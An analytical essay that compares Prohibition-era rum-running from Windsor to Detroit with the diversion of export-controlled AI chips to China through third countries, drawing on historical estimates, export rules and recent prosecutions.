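# Rum-running at Detroit and Windsor as a guide to AI chip smuggling: how supply bans leak through neighbouring countries

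## Two supply bans: liquor in the 1920s and AI chips since 2022

A supply ban is a law that forbids the sale or movement of a good without removing the demand for it. The United States has imposed two that are similar enough to compare. During Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, it banned the trade in alcoholic drink within its borders. Since October 2022 it has required a licence to sell the most advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to China, with a presumption that it will refuse licences for the best of them.

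Both bans leaked through other countries. On the usual account, most smuggled liquor crossed the Detroit River from Windsor, Ontario, where exporting it was legal, and advanced chips have reached China through firms in third countries. Leakage means the share of a stated total that reaches the banned market despite the ban. No published study appears to compare the two cases, so any comparison has to draw on separate records of each.

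### Prohibition, 1918 to 1933

Michigan went dry before national Prohibition. Its voters approved a statewide ban in November 1916, and it took effect on 1 May 1918. Ohio, a short drive south of Detroit, stayed wet until the spring of 1919, so for the first year bootleggers drove liquor up from Toledo. By the time national Prohibition began, Detroit's bootleggers had twenty months' practice in supplying a dry city, and they needed a new source of liquor more than new skills.

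The national ban came from the Eighteenth Amendment and the National Prohibition Act of October 1919, usually called the Volstead Act. The amendment, which the states ratified on 16 January 1919 and which took effect a year later, prohibited the "manufacture, sale, or transportation of intoxicating liquors" for drinking, along with their import and export. It did not define "intoxicating" or set penalties. Congress did both in the Volstead Act, which it passed over President Woodrow Wilson's veto. The Act set the limit at half of one per cent alcohol, so the ban covered beer and light wine as well as spirits.

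Drinking was never a federal crime, and households could keep liquor they had bought before the ban and serve it at home to family and guests. Doctors could prescribe whiskey, clergy could obtain wine for religious rites, and licensed plants could still make industrial alcohol. In 1930 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Farrar* that buying a drink was not in itself an offence under the Act. The law therefore applied mainly to people who made, transported or sold liquor.

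The liquor ban was also very hard to adjust. Congress raised the maximum penalties in 1929, but the core of the ban was in the Constitution, so only another amendment could change it. In the spring of 1933 Congress legalised weak beer, and on 10 April Michigan became the first state to ratify the Twenty-first Amendment. The amendment ended national Prohibition on 5 December 1933 and let each state keep its own ban.

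### What an AI chip is, and how to count them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Training an AI model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on data, consists mostly of such operations, and so does running the model afterwards. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. A single one costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Operators mount them in servers and link thousands of servers in data centres.

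A few firms design nearly all AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia matters most for smuggling. Its recent chips include, from oldest to newest generation, the A100, the H100 and H200 in the "Hopper" family, and the B200 in the "Blackwell" family. Nvidia designs these chips in the United States but does not manufacture them. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes the H200 in Taiwan.

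Governments care how many of these chips a country has because the number limits what its AI developers can do. In its sales database, Epoch AI describes the total stock of chips and its growth rate as a key factor in the field's ability to do research and to train and deploy models. The American government's concern is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued its latest rule in November 2026 and listed better weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses it fears. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including what China makes for itself.

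Counting chips one by one would mislead, since a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's conversion is

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

where the operations are calculations on 8-bit numbers, a compact format now common in AI work. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 as its yardstick because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

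The unit counts only a chip's specified peak arithmetic speed, but usefulness also depends on memory and on how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. The H200 counts as one H100 because its peak speed is the same, although it has more and faster memory. This weakness matters particularly for China because of the H20, which Nvidia built for the Chinese market. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has good memory, which suits it to running trained models. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the American ban on them, but these count as only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. That figure understates how useful the chips were to customers who wanted to run models rather than train them.

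### The chip rules, 2022 to 2026

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Bureau decides which goods need a licence, for which destinations and for which customers. American controls before 2022 covered chip-making equipment or particular companies, such as Huawei, which the Bureau put on a restricted list in 2019. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, recounts the first rounds of the broader ban. The main steps since then are listed below.

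- October 2022: the Commerce Department imposes controls on all chips above set technical limits. Nvidia responds with versions slowed just enough to remain legal for sale in China.
- October 2023: Commerce tightens the limits and widens their scope. Nvidia then develops the still weaker H20. From 17 November 2023 a licence requirement also applies to companies with Chinese headquarters, wherever in the world they operate.
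- January 2025: in its last days the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world with different tiers of countries. In May the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- April 2025: Commerce requires a licence for the H20 as well. It lifts the restriction in July, after which China restricts H20 imports itself.
- September 2025: the Bureau extends its controls to affiliates of the firms on its restricted lists, then suspends the change in November. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.
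- January 2026: the Bureau opens a lawful route to China for the H200 and similar chips, which President Donald Trump had announced in December.
- 31 May 2026: the Bureau confirms that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms still need a licence.
- 19 November 2026: a new rule takes effect on remote access to chips and on countries with a high risk of diversion, which means sending a lawfully bought good on to a buyer or use that the law forbids. The same rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

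Before January 2026 the Bureau reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers describe as an effective bar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The new rule, in the Federal Register (2026), replaced the presumption with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the firm has shipped to customers in the United States. The chips have to travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive. The legality of this tariff is doubtful because the 2018 Act forbids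 fees "in connection with" an export licence and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but no court had ruled on the point when the Congressional Research Service wrote in March.

The May 2026 guidance cleared up a confusion the government had created. On paper, the 2023 requirement for companies headquartered in China had moved into the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government was not enforcing. Exporters could reasonably wonder whether a Chinese firm's subsidiary in an uncontrolled country was now free to buy chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the older requirement had never lapsed, but for about a year at least some sellers had been unsure of one of the ban's central provisions.

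The November rule covers computing power that Chinese companies use without importing anything. Until then, a Chinese firm could generally rent time on advanced chips in a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as preventing evasion through data centres in third countries. (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in such documents.) According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence is needed when a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works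 on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Operators already above it have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and adds a licence requirement for five named countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

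As of early December 2026, the Bureau presumes denial of a licence to send Blackwell chips to a customer in China or to that customer's subsidiary in Europe. An H200 can go to China from the United States with a licence, but the Bureau still presumes denial for an H200 leaving for China from any other country. None of these rules requires a chip to report its location, which is the aim of the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025.

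The legal H200 trade has been smaller than American rules permit because China also restricts imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Beijing had let the first chips in by August, but that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, and around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them, and gave no reason.

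### How the two bans differ in form

In the 1920s the United States banned the sale of liquor to its own people, while distilleries operated across the border in Canada. Since 2022 it has banned the sale to China of advanced AI chips that American firms design.

| | Prohibition | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the ban | The consuming country, on itself | The designing country, on a foreign market |
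| Where the good came from | Canada and other countries, and illegal stills at home | Mostly factories in Taiwan, to American designs |
| Position of the buyer | Sale illegal; the ordinary purchaser committed no federal offence | Resale legal inside China; Beijing limits some imports for its own reasons |
| Lawful supply that remained | Medicinal, religious and industrial alcohol | Licensed chips, weaker chips, rented computing below the threshold |
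| Where the banning government's police can work | At the border and in the banned market | At home, and abroad only with help from others |
| How the ban changes | By constitutional amendment | By agency rule, in most years since 2022 |

Selling whiskey in Detroit was a crime, whereas selling controlled chips within China is not illegal, as Epoch AI notes in its smuggling study. But neither country's own law did much to deter buyers. The larger difference is in who could be arrested. Federal agents could raid a Detroit bar, but no American officer can raid a chip dealer in Shenzhen, so all enforcement has to happen before the chips reach China. Two other differences favour the chip ban. Anyone with sugar and a still could make liquor, while almost nobody can make an advanced chip. American law also applies to a chip after it leaves the country, including on re-export, when it is sent from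 the country that first imported it to another. Washington claimed no comparable power over Canadian whiskey.

China's import limits have no counterpart on the American side in the 1920s, and they make it harder to treat China as a single banned market with a single unmet demand. The H200s in Hong Kong already meet American export rules, which treat Hong Kong as part of China, but Beijing is holding them back. Someone who carried them into mainland China without approval would be evading a Chinese rule, and that should not count as leakage from the American ban.

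The lack of any policing inside China should make the chip ban leakier than Prohibition, but the small number of producers should make it tighter. Under Prohibition, heavy traffic came through one neighbour, smugglers could absorb repeated seizures, liquor was diverted from licensed users, and smuggling moved to another route after one closed (displacement). Each of these patterns depended on particular facts about the good, the border and the law. Which of them should we expect again with chips?

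## The Detroit River route and the three-quarters figure

Detroit is the standard example of a supply ban that leaked through one neighbour, and the leak began with two mismatched liquor laws. Ontario had a prohibition law from 1916 to 1927, but it governed only buying and selling inside the province, while Ottawa controlled distilling and export. On 1 January 1920 a wartime Canadian federal ban on the international liquor trade lapsed, and Canadian firms could again sell abroad. The American ban took effect sixteen days later. In *Prohibition and the Smuggling of Intoxicating Liquors between the Two Saults*, a study of a crossing farther north, Lefebvre counted these two similar but distinct laws among the largest obstacles to enforcement.

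### From the distillery to the dock

A typical case of Canadian whisky in the 1920s came from a distillery with a federal licence. Ontario alone had 45 licensed distilleries and breweries in 1920, according to Crime Library, a true-crime website. While the provincial ban lasted, the distiller could not supply a bar in Windsor but could sell to a customer abroad. A railway took the case to the border, where an exporter stored it on one of the "export docks" along the Canadian bank of the river, at Windsor, Sandwich, LaSalle or Amherstburg.

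The legality of this business was in some doubt for the first year and a half, but this did not hold it back. Warnes (1997), in *Rumrunning on the Detroit River*, reports that nearly 900,000 cases went to the Canadian border towns in the first seven months of 1920. On 11 August 1921 a Canadian police magistrate ruled that shipments of beer and liquor to the United States were lawful and that the government had no power to stop them. Three workers from Ecorse, a village on the Michigan bank, took their savings to Montreal, bought 25 cases of whiskey, drove them to Windsor and rowed them across the river. They paid for a second trip and a third with the profit.

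A boat also could not leave without a clearance, the customs paper that lets a ship leave port with a declared cargo and destination, and the exporter had to fill in a form called a B-13. The best account of the procedure comes from *The King v. Carling Export Brewing and Malting Company Limited* (1929), in which the Canadian government sued the Carling brewery for sales tax and a tax per gallon on beer that the brewery said was exempt because it had been exported. Justice Audette of the Exchequer Court of Canada described what happened at the dock. The boat reported its arrival to Canadian customs and loaded the beer. An officer checked the cargo, stamped the B-13 and cleared the boat for an American port. Carling sent the invoice to the buyer, who lived in the United States.

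Audette held that this was export in the ordinary legal sense, so Carling owed no tax on the beer. He took it as supporting evidence that Canadians drank very little of this rice lager, which Americans preferred, and that the empty kegs came back through Canadian customs with duty paid on them. Carling did have to pay tax on beer it had sold without a B-13 and on beer that a customer had resold in Canada. According to the Exchequer Court of Canada's list of appeals, the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada in 1930 and then the Privy Council in London, which allowed the appeal before it. Whoever owed the tax in the end, Audette's description explains why a brewer would want the stamped form as proof of export.

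Many forms falsely named Cuba, Mexico, Nassau or Venezuela as the destination, so this part of the trade was not quite lawful. Shippers could legally write "Detroit", but they probably lied to avoid tax. Canada charged an export duty on liquor bound for the United States and none on liquor bound elsewhere, so a motorboat that cleared for Cuba and crossed to Michigan evaded the duty. Harry Low, the Windsor exporter who ran Carling when the government sued it, owned cargo ships whose papers named Cuban or West Indian ports. When the authorities closed 30 liquor docks at Windsor in the late 1920s, Time magazine remarked that the official reason was evasion of the export tax, although it was well known that shipments for "Cuba" went straight across the river. Ontario's liquor board also complained that export liquor was coming back into the province, often diluted, and being sold through unlicensed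 channels.

A customs officer who doubted a form could do little about it. In January 1929 American delegates asked Ottawa to refuse clearance to ships carrying goods that American law kept out. Potter wrote in *The Positions of Canada and the United States*, a comment in the American Journal of International Law, that the Canadian justice department had reportedly held that this would be illegal without an act of Parliament. Parliament passed one in 1930. Ottawa had instead offered information about ships and cargoes. Potter thought the Canadian position defensible, since no state could rightly demand help in enforcing a standard of conduct that other states had not accepted.

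Some Canadian officers still took bribes. A royal commission on the customs service recommended action against three of them, at Windsor, Kingsville and Sandwich, according to a newspaper report in the Ontario Community Newspapers archive. Witnesses testified that the money came from a brewery, a liquor export warehouse and people who wanted to smuggle liquor on the ferries. Since exporting liquor was legal, the exporters were presumably paying for speed, or for an officer's silence about false destinations and liquor that never left Ontario.

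### Across the river

The whisky became contraband when the boat crossed the international boundary in midstream. Canadian police searched departing boats for weapons and let the liquor through. American patrols could not pursue the crews back into Canadian waters. In June 1929 men on one boat fired at a customs patrol, turned for home and fired again after crossing the boundary.

That incident comes from Papers Past's *Hoover Clears for Action*, a New Zealand newspaper's reprint of American reports from the summer of 1929. It includes a dispatch by James C. Young of the New York Times, who wrote that a fast motorboat could cross the river in no more than four minutes from a standing start. The river is about thirty miles long and less than a mile wide in places. Detroit, on the American side, was the fourth-largest city in the United States and had railways and main roads to the rest of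 the country.

Geography helped the smugglers most in combination with Canadian law. Because the Canadian docks were legal, a runner could keep his stock there in the open, within sight of Detroit, and wait. He ran a serious legal risk only during the few minutes he spent on the American side of the river and at the landing, and he chose when to cross. Ken Dahlka, a former runner, described the method in *Rumrunners* (Heenan, 1975), a student newspaper article. He stayed close to the Canadian shore until no patrol boat was in sight, then dashed across and unloaded into waiting cars or nearby garages. A 1923 Ford sedan held 30 cases. On some days he crossed eight or nine times. Spotters on the islands followed the patrols and signalled with flashing lights. A Detroit News press photograph, *Prohibition, Smuggling, Detroit River, Detroit, 1929* (1929), shows a runner on a dock in Sandwich waiting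 for the signal that he can land at 17th Street.

Smugglers kept crossing in winter by driving over the frozen river. One morning in February 1930, a Detroit News journalist at the Amherstburg beer docks saw 75 cars set out across the ice, ten of them with Ohio number plates. Warnes estimates that the drive took about six minutes, and quotes a driver who feared the ice more than the law. Smugglers also used an underwater tramway between Mud Island and Ecorse, which customs officers found in September 1929. A 500-foot cable guided a sled that carried 15 to 20 cases at a time.

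Most of the corruption and local help was on the American side. Fighting Island, which lies in the river between the LaSalle export docks and Ecorse, hid boats from the patrols. According to Warnes, dozens of boats moored each day at the Ecorse municipal dock, in the middle of the village, and their crews loaded cars and trucks while residents, police and officials watched. The runners paid as many as 25 schoolboys to keep lookout. Runners also sat on local juries, and only the federal courts convicted anyone from Ecorse. When about 30 customs inspectors seized a boat's crew there in 1928, more than 200 people came to free the prisoners. They slashed the inspectors' tires and blocked the alley with cars, and the inspectors had to force their way out. Sympathy extended to senior officials. State police who raided the Deutsches Haus, a Detroit drinking place, found a congressman, a sheriff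 and the mayor among some 800 people inside, according to the Reuther Library article *The Windsor-Detroit Funnel*.

Officials also took bribes. John Wozniak of Ecorse ran a fleet with 25 unarmed sailors and bribed Customs Border Patrol officers until federal investigators broke up the bribery ring in 1928. Heenan reports that 14 customs inspectors were indicted that year in a $2 million graft scheme, and that the downriver town of Trenton was practically a free port until federal agents arrested its police chief in 1930. The Spectator's *Canada and U.S. Prohibition* (1929) described customs officials on both sides of the border as easily bribed.

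Once the whisky was ashore, runners moved it from Ecorse to Lincoln Park, Wyandotte and the neighbouring village of Ford, where distributors supplied the big Detroit customers. Some syndicates paid farmers $20,000 or more to store liquor in their barns. The rest went by road, or by rail in freight cars with forged seals, to cities including Chicago, Cleveland and St. Louis.

### Where the three-quarters figure comes from

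Nearly every modern account says that three-quarters of the liquor smuggled into the United States crossed the Detroit River. Wayne State University Press uses the figure to advertise Philip Mason's history *Rumrunning and the Roaring Twenties* but gives no basis for it. The Reuther Library, which Mason used to direct, repeats the figure and refers readers to his book for more detail. Mason worked from police and court records, newspapers and interviews. These sources can document many crossings, but they cannot establish how much liquor entered the country elsewhere, which is needed to calculate the river's share.

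The figure is sometimes attached to older documents that do not contain it. Nelson's *"U.S.A. Lawlessness" in Western Mail (October 16th, 1923)*, on a University of Michigan website, introduces a Welsh newspaper item by saying that three-fourths of the smuggled liquor came across the Detroit River. The item covers a speech in which Senator Borah compared wealthy rum-runners with communists, and reports that six men had drowned while landing liquor. It contains no estimates, and the three-fourths figure comes from Nelson's introduction, written about a century later.

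The sourcing is firmer for a 1929 estimate, which gives a different number for a different quantity. Young reported that officials at "Prohibition quarters" estimated that 85% of the liquor entering the United States *from Canada* came through the Detroit area. Time reported that Seymour Lowman, the assistant secretary of the Treasury in charge of Prohibition, tightened his blockade of the river on the basis of the same percentage. Neither Young nor Time explained where it came from. Heenan credits the Nation magazine with another estimate of Detroit's share, for 1928, so such claims were evidently circulating by the end of the decade. Later writers also credit the federal Prohibition Bureau with saying that four-fifths of the nation's contraband liquor came from Detroit. ClickOnDetroit's *How rum running became one of Detroit's biggest industries during Prohibition era* (2018) is typical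 in repeating the figure with no more support than the words "it's estimated".

Retellings have kept the percentage between 75 and 85 but changed what it measures. A radio story by KPBS (2016), for example, made it a share of the country's whole illegal liquor trade. Fornology's *Canadian Prohibition Loophole Fuels Roaring Twenties in United States* (2018), a blog post, cites a Customs estimate about Canada that doesn't give Detroit's share.

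| Who gives the figure | Share | Share of what | Came from or through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, in 1929 reports | 85% | Liquor entering the US from Canada | The Detroit area |
| Wayne State University Press | 75% | Illegal liquor brought into the US | The Detroit River |
| Reuther Library | 75% | Alcohol smuggled into the US | The river, Lake St. Clair and nearby waterways |
| Crime Library | 75% | Liquor supplied to the US | The river, Lake St. Clair and the St. Clair River |
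| KPBS | Up to 75% | The country's illegal liquor trade | Detroit |
| ClickOnDetroit | Four-fifths | The nation's contraband supply | Detroit |
| Fornology | 80% | Illegal spirits brought into the US | Canada as a whole |

The 1929 estimate that 85% of Canadian liquor came through Detroit fits the modern figure of 75% of all smuggled liquor only if Canada supplied about 88% of the total. With the 80% that Fornology reports, Detroit's share would be 68%. That is not far below 75%, and the modern figure may be a rounded version of a similar calculation, though no one seems to have set one out. Even 68% is generous, because some Canadian whisky entered by sea after travelling through the Caribbean or the French islands off Newfoundland. There was also a large coastal trade unconnected to the Great Lakes. Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, describes passengers and crew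 on ocean liners handing cases down to speedboats as the ships slowed to dock in New York.

Volume estimates do not settle Detroit's share either. Heenan collected several for 1929. Lowman thought 21 million gallons entered the whole country. The Detroit Times claimed at least 5.2 million gallons came into Detroit, and the Detroit News reported that 6 million cases, or 7.2 million gallons, passed through the area. On these numbers Detroit handled between a quarter and a third of the national total. But the Detroit News conversion works out to only 1.2 gallons a case. If a case held twelve quart bottles, or three gallons, the 6 million cases would come to 18 million gallons, or 86% of Lowman's total. The 6 million figure may itself be a peak month multiplied by twelve, since Young put the busiest months at 500,000 cases each.

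There is no sign that the three-quarters figure came from a count, and officials of the time could not have made one because they did not know the total. For its *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931), the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement, usually called the Wickersham Commission after its chairman, had surveys from nearly every state and testimony from the officials in charge. It still found it hard to estimate imports "with assurance" and gave no share for Detroit, though it said that Canada was the main source of smuggled liquor and that river boats had been especially effective at Detroit. The London Times's Canadian correspondent, in a report reprinted in Papers Past's *A Roaring Trade*, ranked Windsor first among the smuggling centres on the border but also described a profitable traffic between Quebec and Vermont. Detroit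 was very probably the busiest single crossing for much of the period, but anything more exact is a guess. One percentage for all thirteen years would be doubtful anyway, because smugglers changed routes as enforcement shifted.

Estimates of how many local people took part are no better. Warnes says nearly 25% of the Ontario population near the river took part in early 1920, but doesn't name a source.

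### Smuggled liquor as a share of all illicit liquor

Even if the three-quarters figure were exact, it would be the share of smuggled liquor that crossed the Detroit River, not the share of all the liquor Americans drank, most of which never crossed a border. Likewise, evidence that most smuggled chips pass through one country would not show that most of China's chips are smuggled.

The best figures for liquor are in *Separate Report of Monte M. Lemann*, written by a member of the Wickersham Commission who declined to sign its recommendations. Lemann took the Canadian government's count of all alcoholic drinks declared for export, to every destination, in the year to 31 March 1930, which was 4,816,291 imperial gallons, or about 5.8 million US gallons. To see how large the smuggled supply could possibly be, he assumed that all of it ended up in the United States, though he did not believe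 it had.

Two other quantities complete the comparison. The Prohibition Bureau estimated that illicit stills might have produced 59.9 million gallons of 100-proof spirit (half alcohol by volume) in the year to June 1930, a figure it derived from the supply of sugar, grain and molasses. The Director of Prohibition put the industrial alcohol that found its way to drinkers in the same year at 9 million proof gallons. Treating the Canadian exports as if they were all spirits of the same strength gives

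smuggled share of illicit spirits = 5.8 ÷ (5.8 + 59.9 + 9.0) = about 8%

If three-quarters of the liquor smuggled into the United States crossed at Detroit, that route carried about 6% of the country's illicit spirits.

The calculation is rough, and some of its faults make 8% too high. The Canadian total of 5.8 million gallons includes beer, so the spirits alone must have come to less. People in other countries also drank some of the exports. The 5.8 million gallons would be less than 1% by volume of all illicit drink, which included some 118 million gallons of wine and 684 million of beer. That share understates the importance of smuggling, since most of the imports were whisky, which is far stronger than beer, and people made most of the illicit wine and beer at home or close by.

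The 8% figure is too low for other reasons as well. Audette had found that Carling, a large brewery, sold strong beer without any B-13, so the export figures missed some commercial trade. Lemann, however, thought that undeclared liquor could come only from individual buyers in Canada and could not amount to much. French wine and brandy, West Indian rum and Dutch gin also reached American drinkers, some of it without appearing in any Canadian record. It is also unclear whether the Canadian total counted foreign whisky that passed through Canada. Re-exports of whisky, almost all of them to the United States, had grown more than fourfold in the three years to 1929. The year may also be unrepresentative, because it included the blockade of the Detroit River that began in the summer of 1929.

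Other estimates of the smuggled quantity show how much these faults could matter. The highest official figure is Lowman's 21 million gallons, which he gave while running a campaign against smugglers. The lowest comes from the Prohibition Bureau's total of 69.8 million proof gallons of spirits from all sources. Subtracting the output of the stills and the diverted industrial alcohol leaves only about 0.9 million gallons for everything else, including smuggling.

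| Estimate of smuggled liquor | Gallons | Share of illicit spirits | Detroit's part, if it had three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What remains in the Prohibition Bureau's total | 0.9 million | 1% | 1% |
| All declared Canadian exports, year to March 1930 | 5.8 million | 8% | 6% |
| Lowman's estimate for 1929 | 21 million | 23% | 18% |

The estimate of the stills' output is the least reliable number in the table, and it affects every row. Lemann conceded that it could only be a guess, though he also called it the lowest estimate he had seen for that year. Halving it would raise declared Canadian exports from 8% to 13% of illicit spirits. For those exports to make up a quarter, the officials would have had to overstate the stills' output about sevenfold.

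Lemann's colleagues on the Wickersham Commission called estimates based on export declarations "fallacious". Over three years the whisky that Canada declared for the United States had stayed level, while in five years its declared whisky exports to the British West Indies had more than doubled and those to St Pierre had almost quadrupled, far beyond what anyone there could drink. Those places were transit depots, which import a good mainly to send it on to a banned market. This problem affects estimates that count only the liquor declared for the United States. Lemann counted exports to every destination, so his total already includes a case with false papers for Havana. The commission's better point against him is that Canadian production kept rising with no matching rise in what Canadians drank, which suggests that some liquor left without any declaration.

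The commission agreed with Lemann that illicit distilling was the chief source of liquor for the time being. They differed over how hard smuggling would be to stop. Lemann thought the difficulties "are exaggerated" and that faster boats, more destroyers and two or three hundred extra customs men would eliminate most of it. His colleagues described a rich and well-organised business that could afford the best engineers and whatever bribes it needed. Lemann's case is stronger on quantity than on policing, because a trade can be a small part of the national supply and still be very hard to shut down.

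He also suggested that smuggling looked much larger than his figures indicated because much of the liquor Americans bought as imported was moonshine with a false label.

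## How banned AI chips reach China through third countries

Few factories can make advanced chips, so nearly all the banned Nvidia chips in China were first sold in the ordinary way to a customer somewhere else. Several firms handle a chip between that sale and its arrival in China, and most have some chance of noticing where it is going.

Most public evidence about how these firms behave comes from American criminal cases. A charge is only an allegation until the defendant pleads guilty or a court convicts. The cases also cover only the schemes that investigators found, which may be the careless ones.

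### From the chip designer to the Chinese buyer

Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers and distributors, not to the companies that will use them. Nvidia and the server maker can still ask who the user is, and a failed order from 2023 shows how much they can find out. In a March 2026 press release, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English agreed in May 2023 to obtain servers for China by ordering them in the names of Thai companies. That October, according to the department, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a hardware company in California. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China, and he signed a certificate that none of the servers was going there.

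English paid more than $20 million in January 2024. When the seller scheduled a compliance review, English asked it to add his two partners to the emails. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai firm was among the recipients. The chip designer then tried to verify the Thai user and could not. The sale fell through, as did an order that spring for another 500 servers through a second Thai company. The seller and the chip designer both gave up a large sale, but the buyer's carelessness made the scheme easier to detect. A customer who kept his Chinese partner off the emails and hired someone in Bangkok to answer the phone would have been harder to catch.

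A distributor or reseller may come between the server maker and the customer. The reseller knows its own buyer, but the chip designer may not. Sometimes the concern is who owns the reseller. Inspur, a Chinese technology company under American sanctions, owns part of Aivres Systems, a server company in California. The Wall Street Journal put the stake at 33%, according to Asia Times. The September 2025 rule that extended controls to affiliates of restricted firms applied only to stakes of 50% or more, so it would not have covered Aivres even if the Bureau of Industry and Security had not suspended the rule.

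The next buyer may be a front company, a firm that buys in its own name for a hidden customer. In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that two men used a Tampa property company, Janford Realtor, to buy Nvidia chips for China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the company had never completed a property deal. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports the prosecutors' claim that the scheme sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Officers stopped two further attempts, which involved ten supercomputers and 50 H200s. The seller's staff or the bank that handled the payments could have asked why a property company that had never completed a deal wanted 400 AI processors.

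Front companies often give an address in Southeast Asia, and until November 2026 this was enough to get past American customs. In a Los Angeles case the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Neither destination required a licence at the time, so an officer who compared the form with the crate would have found nothing wrong. Since the November rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, so the government can ask questions about most buyers in these countries before the goods leave.

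Once the servers arrive, landlords and data-centre operators are best placed to notice signs of smuggling. AI servers use a lot of electricity and are useless until installed, so a tenant with thousands of servers and a small power bill ought to attract attention. But American law doesn't require landlords to report this, and the servers may be sitting in boxes for an innocent reason, such as an unfinished building.

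Brokers connect the Southeast Asian address to the Chinese customer. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes an electric appliance company in eastern China that wanted 300 servers with eight H100s each, an order worth $120 million, and went to a chip broker in Malaysia instead of an authorised distributor. Freight companies then move the goods, and some must handle the same crates under two descriptions. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not exist.

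The final buyer has the least reason to hide, because reselling the chips inside China is legal. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, reviewed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found 374 companies involved in supplying advanced Nvidia chips. Many of the notices named the chips openly and appeared on the military's own procurement channels. Costello concluded that the controls had caused friction and shortages but had not ended military access.

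### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far concerns Super Micro Computer, a server maker in San Jose, California. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, board member and senior vice president for business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors called a "fixer". Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant, and the indictment refers to Super Micro only as "the U.S. Manufacturer".

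In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two allegedly directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors called Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors say the manufacturer sent the servers, which were often assembled in the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on to China. The manufacturer's staff had to approve each allocation of servers, so the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records showing Company-1 as the user.

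Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. This figure covers all its purchases, though news reports usually give it as the value of the diverted goods. The prosecutors' most specific allegation about deliveries is that at least $510 million worth of servers assembled in the United States went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At about $227,000 each, the price in the failed Thai order, that would be some 2,200 servers. Newer models cost more, so the true number may be lower.

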